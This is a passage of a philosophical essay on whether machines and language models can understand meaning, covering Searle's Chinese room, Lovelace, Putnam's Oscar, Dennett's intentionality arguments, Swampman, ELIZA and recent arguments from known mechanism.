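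Searle's critics also combined their replies by imagining a robot that has a brain-simulating computer in its head and behaves exactly like a person. Searle agreed that we would find it irresistible to think the robot understood if we knew nothing more about it. Once we learned that a formal program accounted for everything it did, he said, we would regard it as "an ingenious mechanical dummy". But learning this should change our minds only if we already have reason to think that formal programs can't produce understanding, so it can't supply that reason.

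### Intuition pumps and the luminous room

Block wrote in 1980 that the argument "depends for its force on intuitions that certain entities do not think." In the same year Daniel Dennett called it an "intuition pump", a term he coined while discussing the room with Douglas Hofstadter. An intuition pump is a thought experiment that leads people to a conclusion through a strong reaction to an imagined case rather than a chain of reasoning. The term isn't always an insult, since a reaction to a well-chosen case can be useful, but the reaction is less reliable when the reader doesn't fully grasp the case.

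Readers of Searle's paper probably picture a man who looks up his replies in a book. Running a program that could talk fluently about anything would take far more work than that. If it were a language model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, the man would have to do about seven billion multiplications to produce each token. At one multiplication a second, without sleeping, he would need about 220 years to produce the first token.

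In a related complaint, which Damper quotes, Hofstadter accused Searle of inviting readers to identify with "a non-human which he lightly passes off as a human", since no human being could do what the man in the room does. Hofstadter and Dennett developed the point in *The Mind's I*. Damper thinks this makes the room fail as a thought experiment, because Searle leaves so much for readers to fill in that they each imagine something different and then disagree about it. Damper says we can no more know what it would be like to have memorised such a program than what it is like to be a bat.

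Speed may be part of the problem. Dennett argued that something that thinks too slowly to cope with its surroundings isn't intelligent. This seems true of practical intelligence but not of understanding, which was Searle's subject. If we met aliens who thought a thousand times faster than we do, we wouldn't have to conclude that we had never understood our own languages. The program's speed and size matter mainly because they make our reactions to it less trustworthy.

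The Churchlands illustrated this in 1990 with a thought experiment they called the luminous room. James Clerk Maxwell proposed in the nineteenth century that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and his theory implies that a moving magnet produces such waves. Imagine a man who tests this by waving a magnet in a dark room. The room stays dark, so he concludes that Maxwell was wrong and that electromagnetic waves have nothing to do with light.

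The magnet does produce electromagnetic waves, but the man can wave it only a few times a second, and visible light oscillates hundreds of trillions of times a second. He has the right kind of process, but it is too slow for anyone to see the result. Pinker thinks Searle has done the same thing with understanding, by slowing the brain's computations until they no longer look like thought.

Searle had two answers to this kind of criticism. The first was that his point is logical and doesn't depend on how things seem. In an exchange with Dennett in The New York Review of Books, he said that the man doesn't understand Chinese at all, consciously or unconsciously, because the syntax of a program isn't enough for semantics.

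This makes the room's role in the argument unclear. In 1980 Searle took it as obvious that the man didn't understand, and used this as a reason to believe that syntax isn't enough for semantics. If he now uses the claim about syntax to establish that the man doesn't understand, he can't also use the man to establish that claim. He could drop the room and rely on the claim alone, but then he has to answer the objection about the recipe and the cake.

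His second answer is about causes. Magnets physically produce electromagnetic waves, so faster waves of the same kind could plausibly be light. Searle had argued in 1980 that formal properties have no causal powers of their own, except the power to bring about the next step of the program when a machine is running it. The machine's other physical effects, such as its warmth, don't count, because the same program could run on a machine without them. If he is right, symbols have nothing that could add up to understanding, whatever their speed or number.

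This is the better answer because it identifies a difference between the two cases. But the power to bring about the next step is less trivial than Searle makes it sound. As with the combination lock, the steps of a running program are physical events that cause one another in a definite pattern, and functionalists think understanding consists in the right pattern. They may be mistaken, but Searle doesn't show that they are by pointing out that a program contributes only a pattern. He later argued that even the pattern depends on an observer, which would be a stronger objection if it were true.

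### What a failure of imagination shows

If the critics are right that nobody can really picture the program, then the feeling that nothing in the room understands Chinese is only weak evidence that the system doesn't understand. But discounting that feeling doesn't give us a reason to think the system does understand.

The luminous room can make the critics' case look better than it is, because readers already know that the man with the magnet is wrong. Physicists have evidence, not just intuition, that light is electromagnetic. Maxwell's equations predict waves that travel at the measured speed of light, and instruments can detect waves that oscillate far too slowly for anyone to see. Nobody has a comparable theory of how computation produces understanding, or an instrument that could detect a little of it in a slow room. Someone who heard Maxwell's idea before there was any evidence for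 it would have been foolish to reject it because waving a magnet produced no visible light, but would have had no reason to accept it either.

It also isn't enough to say that the program is unimaginably complex. The weather is unimaginably complex, and few people think it understands anything. The table of replies in Ned Block's thought experiment would be unimaginably large, and Maudlin thinks nobody would call it intelligent. If complexity matters, it must be because of some effect it has.

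Georges Rey objected that Searle treats the program as a conversation manual, while functionalists care about how a system arrives at its replies. He described a "modest mind" that perceives its surroundings, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and how it represents the world, and translates sentences into and out of its own internal representations. He thinks we would have to explain its behavior in the same terms we use for a Chinese speaker.

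The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two further kinds of theory about how such representations might get their content. In the first, a computer state represents kiwis because of its connections to other states, such as those for "bird" and "flightless". In the second, it represents kiwis because it has the right causal connections to actual kiwis. The two can be combined. Either would explain what a large program has that a thin rule book lacks, and we could check whether a particular machine has it.

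Searle accepted neither theory, and he could have the man in the room run any of these programs. The man would carry out the steps for the kiwi state without knowing what a kiwi was. But we have already seen that little follows from his ignorance. The better objection is that a network of connected states might be as empty of meaning as Harnad's all-Chinese dictionary. This objection is serious for the first kind of theory and less serious for the second, and neither it nor the answer to it depends on the Chinese room.

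### What philosophers say about the room

Philosophers have argued about the Chinese room for more than forty years without agreeing. In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed 1,785 English-speaking philosophers from around the world on 100 questions. The question about the Chinese room offered a choice between "doesn't understand" and "understands", according to PhilPapers' *Survey questions*.

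Even a large majority for "doesn't understand" would not show that most respondents accept Searle's argument, because the question is about one imagined system while his conclusion is about every possible program. The Churchlands agreed with him that the room doesn't understand Chinese but thought his argument was bad. Someone might also give that answer because the room has no camera or legs, while believing that a robot with the right program would understand.

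The answers probably also reflect what people already thought about minds. SelfAwarePatterns' *What philosophers believe 2020 edition* (2021) reports that those who said the room understands were somewhat more likely to think that future AI systems will be conscious and that a person could survive having their mind uploaded to a computer. The correlations were weak, and they don't show which opinion came first. But if people's views about computers and minds influence their answers about the room, those answers are not independent evidence for those views.

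## Can something made by people have thoughts of its own?

Instead of using the Chinese room, Feser could defend his claim about computing by arguing that the intelligence a program shows is real but belongs to its programmers.

### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She warned readers not to exaggerate its powers. The engine can follow an analysis, she wrote, but it "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and "can do whatever we know how to order it to perform".

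Turing answered Ada Lovelace in 1950 that machines often took him by surprise, largely because he hadn't worked out carefully what they would do. He thought people who believed machines couldn't surprise us were assuming that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees everything that follows from it. But a beginner who knows all the rules of chess may have no idea which opening move is best.

Turing also thought that a machine could learn. Engineers could write a program to imitate a child's mind, which would be simpler than one imitating an adult's, and then teach it, partly through rewards and punishments. He expected the teacher to know little about what was going on inside the machine. He asked how anyone could be certain that their own original work hadn't simply grown from a seed their teachers planted.

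Halpern, who joined IBM's programming research division in 1957, takes Lovelace's side in *No Ghost in the Machine*. He reads her remark as two claims, that a computer can do *only* what we know how to order it to do, and that it can do *all* of it. The second claim explains why computers keep doing astonishing things without thinking. Programmers keep inventing better algorithms, while the machine goes on performing elementary operations on bits. Halpern calls a program "canned" human thought, and he compares looking for the thinking inside a computer to looking for an orchestra inside a CD player.

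Halpern doesn't think surprise proves anything. An audience is surprised if a magician makes an elephant disappear as promised, but also if he draws back the curtain and the elephant is still there. Halpern is right that we learn little about something from being surprised by it. Nobody thinks a kaleidoscope has ideas, even though it can show patterns its maker never imagined.

The CD player is a less convincing example, though, because an orchestra has already played every note on the disc. When a chess program beats the people who wrote it, it uses their method to find a winning move that none of them had thought of. The New Atlantis' *The Trouble with the Turing Test* quotes a similar point from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. He wrote in 1961 that a programmer can't take all the credit if the program reveals structures he neither anticipated nor could recognise. This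 doesn't mean the machine deserves the rest of the credit. There may be nobody who does, just as nobody deserves credit for the shape of a snowflake.

Halpern also compares the computer to Jeeves, the valet in P. G. Wodehouse's stories, who is marvellous but still a servant. This is an odd choice, because Jeeves does nearly all of his master's thinking.

Machine learning makes it harder to defend the word "only". Halpern describes how a network can learn to pick out pictures of cats without being told what to look for. Its programmers know how to order a machine to learn, but not how to order it to recognise a cat. Even if Lovelace's remark still covers this case, what the network learns doesn't belong to the programmers, any more than a son's knowledge of chemistry belongs to a mother who knows none but ordered him to study it.

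Originating a thought is also different from having one. Most people who understand Pythagoras's theorem learned the proof from somebody else, but their understanding of it is still their own. So even if Lovelace was right that a machine can't originate anything, it might still understand what people gave it. Equally, a program could find a chess move that nobody had thought of without understanding anything about chess.

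### A robot called Oscar

In 1959 the philosopher Paul Ziff argued that robots can't have feelings because they are mechanisms and not living creatures. *Why Machines Can Neither Think nor Feel* (1994) quotes his remark that "there could be a broken-down robot but not a dead one". If he is right, no program, however good, could give a robot feelings.

Putnam (1964), who was still a functionalist then, replied in *Robots* to Ziff and to several similar arguments. He imagined a robot called Oscar with the same psychology as a human being. Oscar's parts are different from ours, but his inner states relate to one another, to what his sensors detect and to what he does in the same way as ours. Putnam asked whether Oscar was conscious, but some of the arguments he considered would apply to understanding too.

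One argument was that a robot only plays back behaviour, as a record plays back music. If Oscar tells a joke and we laugh, we are enjoying his programmer's wit. Putnam answered that this would be true of a robot whose brain was just a library of ready-made routines. But a robot like that couldn't learn anything its programmer didn't know, so it wouldn't have a human psychology. Suppose instead that Oscar starts out as helpless as a newborn, grows up among people and eventually invents a joke. His programmer invented a system that could one day produce new jokes, not the joke itself.

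Another argument was that a robot has no character of its own, because someone could reprogram it at any time to behave in the opposite way, and that a person whom surgeons had reprogrammed so completely would be a kind of monster. Putnam replied that a criminal would not become a monster if a brain operation turned him into a good citizen but left him able to learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal. Since Oscar's psychology is the same as ours, people can reprogram him only as far as they could reprogram a human being.

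That last point holds for Oscar because Putnam imagined him that way. Engineers can change a language model's manner and opinions by further training far more easily than any surgeon could change a person's. But it is hard to see why this should affect whether the model understands anything now. A woman who would forget all her French after a head injury still understands it before the injury.

Putnam thought these arguments shared a worse defect. They rely on the facts that robots are physical systems and that people make them and choose their behaviour in advance. But we could discover that the same is true of us. If we learned that superintelligent beings had designed us and anticipated everything we would ever say, the arguments would imply that we had never been conscious. This seems a good reply, and it works equally well for understanding, because we would still understand what we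 had learned.

Ziff's own argument is harder to answer. As Putnam reports it from a conversation with him, we judge whether a thing is alive by its structure. If something grows in the garden like a flower but is full of gears and tiny furnaces, we call it a clever mechanism, not an unusual plant. Ziff concludes that Oscar isn't conscious, because Oscar isn't alive and only living things can be conscious.

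Putnam imagined two androids with the same psychology and the same kind of designer, one made of soft stuff like living tissue and the other of hardware. By Ziff's test, the soft one may be alive and conscious while the hard one is a mere machine. Putnam didn't believe the meaning of "alive" forces us to say this. We judge whether plants are alive by their structure because they don't do much, but with something that acts like an animal we also consider how its behaviour is organised. He added that we can easily imagine a robot in love, but not a married bachelor.

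He didn't conclude that Oscar was conscious. He imagined robots that build their own robots and wonder whether these are conscious. He thought the first robots could know everything about the second, and would only have to decide whether to accept them as fellow speakers. He thought we are in the same position with Oscar. He would have preferred to call Oscar conscious, because discriminating between soft and hard bodies seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

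Rogers Albritton, who commented on Putnam's paper at the same symposium, found him "too ready to give robots the vote". *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds* objects that Putnam's proposal makes the category of conscious things too broad to be meaningful. A simpler objection is that if Oscar is in pain, it presumably hurts whatever we decide, and if he can follow a proof he has never seen before, he could do so before we accepted him as a fellow speaker. But Putnam's replies about the record and the reprogramming don't depend on his view that the question calls for a decision.

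### The carpenter's bed

Aristotle observed that if you planted a wooden bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, you would get wood and not another bed. Wood grows by itself, but it is a bed only because a carpenter shaped it into one. On this view, an organism has a nature and purposes of its own, but an artefact has only the purposes people give it.

Gaine's *God is an Artificer* summarises a view of this kind held by Feser. It gives Feser a better argument than Lovelace's, because it doesn't require machines to be predictable. Silicon and copper have no tendency of their own to answer questions about hamburgers, and do so only because engineers arranged them that way. However surprising the answers are, an Aristotelian can say that the machine contains no single thing with a nature of its own, and so nothing that could understand.

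Gaine, a Dominican theologian, objects to part of this by appealing to Thomas Aquinas, whom he and Feser both follow. Aquinas wrote that all natural things are in a certain way the artefacts of God. According to Aquinas, God gives things their natures when he makes them, whereas a carpenter only rearranges material that already exists. Gaine is writing about creation, not computers, but if he is right, an artefact can have a nature of its own.

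Feser could answer that only God can make things in this way. But chemists make diamonds, and a synthetic diamond has the same nature as one from a mine. An Aristotelian would say that the carbon turned into diamond by itself once the chemists provided the heat and pressure. That is a reasonable answer, but it means we can't tell whether a thing has a nature of its own just from the fact that people produced it.

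It is also unclear why having a form imposed from outside should prevent something from understanding. Aluminium has no tendency to fly, and an aeroplane has its purpose only because its designers wanted to travel, yet the aeroplane still flies. Feser thinks understanding is different because grasping a concept isn't a material process at all. But then his argument depends on that claim about the intellect, and the distinction between artefacts and organisms adds little to it.

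Searle agrees with Feser about computers, but not because they are artefacts. On his view, a nervous system with the brain's causal powers could think even if engineers had made every cell.

### A coin machine in Panama

The word "milk" on a shopping list is about milk because somebody wrote it to remind herself to buy some. Its meaning is borrowed, or "derived". Her wish for milk seems to be different, since it is about milk without anybody having to interpret it. Philosophers call this original intentionality. Many of them think that people have it and that no machine does, because a machine's states get whatever meaning they have only from us.

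Daniel Dennett attacked this contrast in 1987 by arguing that people don't have original meaning either, at least as his opponents understood it.

Dennett began with an American drinks machine that accepts quarters. When a coin of the right size, weight and material goes in, the machine enters a state he calls Q. Normally Q means that a quarter has arrived. Sometimes a slug, a worthless metal disc, puts the machine into Q, and we call this a mistake. But we could say that Q means "a quarter or a slug of that kind", and then the machine made no mistake. We prefer the first description because the machine's owners want quarters.

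Suppose somebody now ships the machine to Panama to detect quarter-balboas. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so the machine responds to both in the same way. Nothing inside it has changed, but accepting a US quarter is now a mistake.

According to Dennett, when the meaning of the state changed depends on why the machine is there. If the man who holds the Pepsi-Cola franchise in Panama chose the machine because it would accept balboas, it correctly identifies the first balboa it receives. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing, though later ones may mean something once people start relying on the machine.

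Few philosophers would mind Dennett saying this about a drinks machine, but his opponents, who include Searle and Jerry Fodor, object when he says it about people. Dennett imagines a man called Jones who has just arrived from Earth, without knowing it, on a planet that has "schmorses" where we have horses. Only a trained biologist with special equipment could tell the two animals apart. Jones looks out of the window and sees a schmorse. Does he mistakenly think that he sees a horse, or correctly think that he sees a schmorse? Dennett's opponents believe that one answer must be right, even if nobody can find out which. Dennett thinks that if both answers fit everything we could know about Jones, there is no further fact that makes one of them right.

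### The sleeper's robot

In Dennett's second example, you want to see the twenty-fifth century, and the only way is to sleep in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for more than four hundred years, and you can't expect your descendants to look after it. A fixed installation might end up in the way of a new freeway, so you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can move.

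The robot has to find energy and detect and avoid danger. Other people may have had the same idea, so it may have to compete with their robots for fuel or form alliances with them. Because you will be unconscious, you have to let it make its own plans. Some of these could take a century, and some may be bad for you. Another robot might even talk it into giving up its mission.

Dennett's opponents say that all of the robot's apparent planning has only borrowed meaning, because you built it to protect you. Dennett replies that if so, our meaning is borrowed too, because we also exist to preserve something else. In *The Selfish Gene*, the biologist Richard Dawkins described organisms as survival machines for their genes. Genes can't look after themselves, so natural selection has equipped them with bodies and brains that do it for them. Like the robot, we may pursue goals of our own that do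 our genes no good.

An obvious objection is that genes have no meaning for us to borrow. Dennett agrees that genes are stupid and that natural selection has no foresight and represents nothing, but he says selection can still favour a feature for one reason rather than another. Hearts survived because they circulate blood, not because of their rhythm. He thinks only facts like this settle what our mental states are for, and therefore what they mean. Where these facts support two interpretations equally well, he thinks neither is the real one. He says a shopping list in the head, like one on paper, has meaning only through its role in a larger scheme of purposes.

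It seems to me more natural to describe what Dennett has shown in another way.

"Borrowed" meaning was supposed to be meaning a thing has only because someone else uses or interprets it, and natural selection doesn't interpret anybody. A woman gets her eyes from her parents, but her ability to see doesn't depend on whether they think she can. In the same way, our thoughts could exist because of natural selection and still be fully our own.

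This helps Dennett's opponents maintain that people have original meaning, but it also makes it harder for them to deny that the robot has it. By 2300 the robot's owner has been asleep for centuries, and everyone else who knew what it was for is dead. It still avoids floods and finds fuel. Its designer's work explains how it came to have its internal states, but nobody is interpreting them now.

### Searle's objection to meaning from evolution

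Searle (1992) calls it "a very deep mistake" to look for the source of meaning in evolution (*John Searle on Naturalizing Content*, an excerpt from *The Rediscovery of the Mind*). Meaning involves standards, because beliefs can be true or false and reasoning can be good or bad. Searle says that blind causal relations can't contain standards, any more than one billiard ball can be wrong to hit another. He thinks Darwin's great achievement was to remove purpose from biology, so it makes no sense to appeal to Darwin to put it back.

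Dennett can accept that evolution has no goals, because he needs only the claim that a heart that stops pumping has failed at what hearts are for. Searle denies that this is a plain fact about the heart. He says it is a fact that hearts pump blood, but we say they are *supposed* to because we value life. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality* (1993), Dennett continued to defend the connection between evolution and explanations in terms of purposes.

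Searle's objection is serious, but it also causes trouble for his own view. Neurons affect one another causally, and no single neuron seems to be right or wrong about anything. If blind causes can't produce standards, it is puzzling how a brain could. Searle thinks that brains produce meaning as a biological fact, and that we don't yet know how. But then he can't rule out other physical processes just because they are blind.

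### Learning, selection and Swampman

Fred Dretske wanted to explain how a physical state could misrepresent something regardless of how anyone interprets it. A doorbell rung by a short circuit doesn't indicate that someone is at the door. It is supposed to, but only because people installed it for that purpose. Dretske thought that learning could give a state such a function without anyone assigning it. If an animal learns to respond to an inner state because that state has occurred along with food, indicating food becomes the state's function. When the state later occurs without food, the animal has made a mistake.

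He applied this to Dennett's robot. In a letter to Dennett, he said that people could in principle create an artefact that *acquired* original intentionality, but not one that had it from the start. However well the engineers foresaw what the robot would encounter, its states would at first have only the functions the engineers had assigned. After the robot had learned for itself, some of those states could have functions of their own.

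Fodor objected that Dretske needs a sharp line between the period when a state is acquiring its meaning and the period when it can be mistaken, and questioned whether there is one. Dretske also had to deny that anyone has innate concepts. Dennett couldn't see why selection over many generations couldn't give a state its meaning if learning over a lifetime can.

Ruth Millikan relies on selection to explain what a signal is about. A frog will snap at a lead pellet tossed past it. Frogs have the eye signal that prompts this because it helped their ancestors catch food, and it helped only when the small dark thing moving past was edible. So on Millikan's view, the signal is about food, and a frog that swallows the pellet has made a mistake. If the signal meant only "small dark moving thing", it would have been correct.

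In 1987 Donald Davidson described a case that tests all such theories. Lightning destroys Davidson in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, walks home, greets Davidson's friends in English and appears to write philosophy. Nobody notices any difference. But Davidson denied that Swampman recognised the friends, since it had never met them, or that it meant anything by the word "house", since it had never learned the word. He didn't see how it could have any thoughts.

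In 1984, Millikan had accepted the same consequence for an accidental double. Many people find it unbelievable and see it as a reason to reject her theory. Searle would presumably say that Swampman understands English immediately, because its brain has the same causal powers as Davidson's. A functionalist who considers only the brain's current organisation would also say that Swampman understands English.

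If lightning had made Swampman as a copy of a surgeon, it could take out an appendix as well as she could and explain each step to a student. It would have her abilities and a brain organised just as hers was. Someone who thinks it understands nothing must therefore mean that its words and thoughts aren't about anything. Even that claim is easier to believe of its apparent memories of particular friends than of its arithmetic.

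### Could training supply the right history?

A language model isn't like Swampman, because it has a history. Its weights are as they are because of how earlier versions of them performed. Whether this is the right kind of history depends on the theory:

| View | Does Swampman have thoughts at first? | Could training give a network thoughts of its own? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | No | Possibly, since it is a kind of learning |
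| Millikan | No | Possibly, depending on what training selected for |
| Davidson | No | Doubtful without dealings with people and things |
| Dennett | Probably yes, judging by what it can do | Yes, in the only sense in which we have them |
| Searle | Presumably yes | Not by making it run a better program |

Dretske's theory fits language models surprisingly well in one respect. Their training has the definite end that Fodor said learning lacks, because engineers stop changing the weights. A critic might reply that engineers also choose the training objective, so any function the network's states acquire is one that people assigned. But trainers choose what to reward a guide dog for, and the dog's recognition of a kerb is still its own. The comparison is imperfect because the dog could perceive kerbs and wanted food before anyone trained it, while an untrained network has nothing comparable.

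Under Millikan's approach, we have to ask what the training selected *for*. Suppose a network has an inner state that occurs when a character in a story hasn't paid his bill. Training preserved this state because it helped the network predict the next words, such as "the waiter ran after him". It would have helped just as much if the restaurant had never existed, and in many of the stories it didn't. The right next word plays the same role for this network as food does for the frog, so the state may be about text rather than unpaid bills.

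This objection isn't decisive, because there is usually a reason why a text continues as it does. People wrote about restaurants after eating in them, so a network that keeps track of how restaurants work will predict their writing better. Most of us also learned about Napoleon only from words, and we can still think about him. Davidson could answer that we learned those words from people with whom we already shared a world of ordinary objects, such as tables and chairs.

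Other kinds of training connect a machine's states more closely to what they might be about. If engineers reward a network only when the program it writes runs correctly, a state that tracks whether the program will crash survives because it accurately predicts what the program will do, and not just what someone would say. A robot that learned to cook by trial and error with real hamburgers would have a similar connection to hamburgers. On Millikan's view, then, two machines that converse equally well could differ in what their states are about because they learned in different ways.

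A random number generator could in principle produce a file with exactly the same weights as a trained language model, though, like Swampman, this is extremely unlikely. Both files would give the same answers to every question through the same inner steps. If meaning depends on history, the trained network might mean something by its answers while the other meant nothing, and we couldn't tell which was which by examining the files.

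## If we can explain everything a machine does, is there any understanding left to find?

In 1714, Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued that nobody could find a perception by looking inside a machine. In section 17 of the *Monadology*, a short summary of his philosophy, he imagines a machine that thinks, feels and perceives, enlarged in proportion until people can walk around in it as in a mill. A visitor would see only parts pushing one another, and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concluded that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

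Someone who could walk around inside a language model would find multiplications and additions instead of cogs. If we can explain everything the model does by this arithmetic, without mentioning understanding, Feser has another reason to say that computing produces only imitation.

Leibniz's mill doesn't establish this by itself. No single cog in a real mill grinds corn, but a visitor can follow the shafts from the water wheel to the millstones and work out that the whole mill does. Leibniz could answer that grinding is only more pushing, so anyone who knew all the motions could deduce it, but nobody could deduce a perception from them. That answer has some force for the feeling of pain. It has less for understanding, if understanding is an ability or a way of organising knowledge, because a patient visitor could work out from the parts how the machine would deal with a new problem.

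### Why the magic crumbles

In *ELIZA* (1966), the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described his program of the same name, which held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. When someone explains a clever program in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away", and the observer sees only a collection of procedures, each easy to follow. The observer thinks "I could have written that" and moves the program from the shelf marked "intelligent" to the one for curios. Weizenbaum wanted his readers to reassess ELIZA in the same way.

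ELIZA looks for a keyword, splits the sentence around it and fits the pieces into a stock reply. Weizenbaum compared this to a foreigner with a good ear who knows little English but wants to seem sympathetic. The foreigner hears "I am very unhappy these days", understands only "I am", and asks, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" The rule treats anything after "I am" the same way, so "I am the eldest of four sisters" would produce "How long have you been the eldest of four sisters?"

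Anyone who learns this has a good reason to stop thinking that ELIZA understands unhappiness, because the rule ignores what the speaker is unhappy about, and even whether she is unhappy at all. The mere existence of an explanation is not the reason. If the explanation of another program showed that it kept track of who was unhappy and why, an observer would have less reason to deny that it understood, even if she could have written the program herself.

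Turing had made a similar remark in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report. He wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent is determined "as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing itself. If we can explain and predict its behaviour, he said, we are little tempted to imagine that it is intelligent. Two people might therefore disagree about the same machine because one of them had found out its rules. He suggested an experiment in which a rather poor chess player faces either another poor player or a man following the steps of Turing's paper chess program. Turing thought the player might find it hard to tell which he was playing.

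This is believable as a remark about people. But Turing called that part of the report "Intelligence as an emotional concept", and one could take him to mean that intelligence itself depends partly on the observer. A card trick, for example, is mysterious to the audience but not to the performer, and neither is mistaken. Understanding doesn't seem to depend on the observer in this way, since a pupil doesn't understand fractions any less once her teacher has worked out how she does them.

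### Vannacci's letter to *Nature*

Vannacci (2026) gives the most exact recent version of the argument in *AI and the human mind*, a letter replying to Chen and colleagues, who had argued that language models already have human-level intelligence. He accuses them of treating both human minds and language models as black boxes, which we can judge only by their outputs. He thinks only the human mind is a black box.

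According to Vannacci, our concept of intelligence comes from human intelligence, a natural phenomenon whose mechanisms nobody yet fully understands. People designed language models, however, and we know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction", even if their complexity makes it hard to retrace the steps to a particular answer. When we attribute intelligence to people, we have no alternative explanation of their behaviour, and Vannacci adds that we don't need one. For language models we have one, because the known mechanism is enough to explain what they do without assuming that they understand anything.

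For Vannacci, unlike Feser, the question is which explanation the evidence supports. He leaves open whether machines could be intelligent, but says we have no reason to think they are while a known mechanism explains their behaviour. Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, likewise insist that we know the mechanism of neural networks because we design them. We may not know it in enough detail, but suppose that we do.

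It still isn't clear what explanation Vannacci considers sufficient. If it is only that engineers trained the network to predict tokens, it explains very little. That is true of both a weak model that can't follow a story about a restaurant and a good one that can, so it doesn't explain what the good one does differently. Similarly, natural selection explains why animals have eyes, but not how an eye focuses. If the explanation is the full list of calculations that produced an answer, it is sufficient, but a full list of what happened in someone's nerve cells would be sufficient in the same sense.

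### Why did the program move its queen?

Suppose a chess program moves its queen away from a square that a knight is attacking. An engineer could trace the move to voltages in the computer's circuits. A chess player watching the game would say that the program moved the queen because the knight threatened it. Both are right, but we can learn from the player's explanation, and not from the engineer's, that the program might well have left the queen alone if the knight had been elsewhere, and that the same program would have made the same move on a different computer.

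In 1975, Putnam gave the example of a board with a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A rigid square peg, fifteen-sixteenths of an inch wide, goes through the square hole but not the round one. In principle, a physicist could work this out from the positions of all the particles in the peg and the board. A much simpler explanation is that the peg measures about 1.33 inches from corner to corner, so it is too wide for the round hole. This explanation could still be true even if the physicist's calculation were complete.

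A full account of a language model's arithmetic therefore needn't rule out the explanation that the model gave the right answer because it understood the story. This doesn't show that the model did understand it. People also say that a thermostat turns on the heating because the room is too cold, but few think it understands anything about cold.

Vannacci could reply that we should prefer the more modest explanation when it is enough. Psychologists have long followed a rule like this with animals. In 1894, C. Lloyd Morgan advised them not to explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental capacity if a lower one would do. His terrier had learned to open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Someone who saw only the finished trick might have thought the dog understood latches, but Morgan had watched it learn by trial and error.

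Morgan's rule is sensible, but it is for choosing between two accounts of what the dog had learned, and these make different predictions. A dog that understood latches should do better with an unfamiliar one than a dog that had only learned to push its head through a particular gap. A complete description of the dog's nerve cells would describe whichever account was true, not add a third, more modest one. Similarly, a language model runs on multiplication and addition whether it has learned how restaurants work or only some phrases people use about them.

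### What if neuroscientists finished their work?

If a complete explanation of how something works ruled out understanding, a complete neuroscience would rule it out in people. If neuroscientists could trace every word of a reader's answer about the burned hamburger back through her nerve cells, they could fully explain the answer without mentioning understanding, but she would still understand English.

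This parity reply works against naturalists, who think that human understanding is part of the physical world. Vannacci appears to be one of them. In *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, a longer Italian version of his letter, he writes that we don't know in detail how understanding and judgement emerge from the brain. If they do emerge from it, a complete physical explanation and real understanding are compatible in at least one case.

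He might answer that people are a special case. Our concept of intelligence comes from human beings, so they will count as intelligent whatever neuroscientists discover, just as the metal in people's rings was still gold after chemists found out what gold was. This seems right, but it means that our ignorance of the brain isn't what entitles us to say that people understand things, so it no longer matters whether the brain or the machine is the one we can't explain.

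Suppose that aliens learn to discuss our novels with us. Our concept of intelligence doesn't come from them, so on Vannacci's argument we could credit them with understanding only as long as we couldn't explain how their nervous systems work. If one of their doctors gave us a textbook that explained this fully, we would have to stop crediting them with understanding. It is hard to believe that having a complete explanation would alone make this difference, though something in the explanation might.

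The reply doesn't work against Feser, who thinks the human intellect is immaterial. He can say that neuroscientists will never fully explain why people say what they do, because part of the explanation isn't physical. Or he can say that they might explain every movement of a speaker's lips and still leave out her grasp of what she was saying. If he chooses the second answer, though, he accepts that a complete mechanism can exist alongside understanding. He would then need a separate argument that a computer has nothing beyond its mechanism, because the mechanism's being complete can't show that.

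Leibniz held a view of this second kind. Later in the *Monadology* he says that bodies act as if there were no souls, and souls as if there were no bodies, though each appears to influence the other. He therefore thought that a person's body was a machine whose movements could be explained entirely mechanically, and that the person still perceived things. His mill example is meant to show that perception doesn't consist in the motions of parts. He couldn't also have used the completeness of the mechanism as evidence that nothing in the mill perceives, because it would equally have been evidence that his readers don't perceive.

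Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) draw a similar contrast between people and machines. They call an AI "transparent" because people can inspect all of its code, and a true subject "opaque" because it has a private inner life. They are writing about consciousness. The parity reply doesn't work against them either, because they are idealists, who think that experience is fundamental and that a living brain is how someone's mental processes appear from the outside.

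But a system can be both "transparent" and "opaque" in the senses used here. A surgeon can inspect a patient's brain but not what it is like to be the patient. If a machine had experiences, an engineer could presumably read all of its code without finding them. Being able to read the code therefore doesn't show that nothing in the machine is private. Bekkers and Ciaunica also argue that AI isn't conscious because only a system that continually produces and maintains itself, as living things do, can be a subject. Whether that's true doesn't depend on anyone being able to inspect the system.

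### Could any evidence go beyond the mechanism?

Vannacci says that to establish that a machine was intelligent, we would need evidence that its known mechanism can't fully account for its behaviour. In the Italian version, he adds that such a proof isn't impossible in principle, but that nobody has given one.

No working computer could meet this demand if it is taken literally. Everything a language model writes follows from its weights, its input and a procedure for picking tokens. If it wrote something that didn't follow from these, an engineer would look for a hardware fault. Even a machine that understood everything would not meet the demand as long as it was working properly.

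The demand makes more sense if it concerns a *particular* mechanism that could produce the right answers without understanding. A critic might suggest that a model has memorised the answers, or that it relies on words that often appear together. Researchers could test the first suggestion by setting unpublished problems, and the second by changing the story so that the usual words lead to the wrong answer. They could also look inside the model to see which procedure it uses. None of this would show that anything besides arithmetic was going on, but it could show that the arithmetic amounted to more than memorisation or word association.

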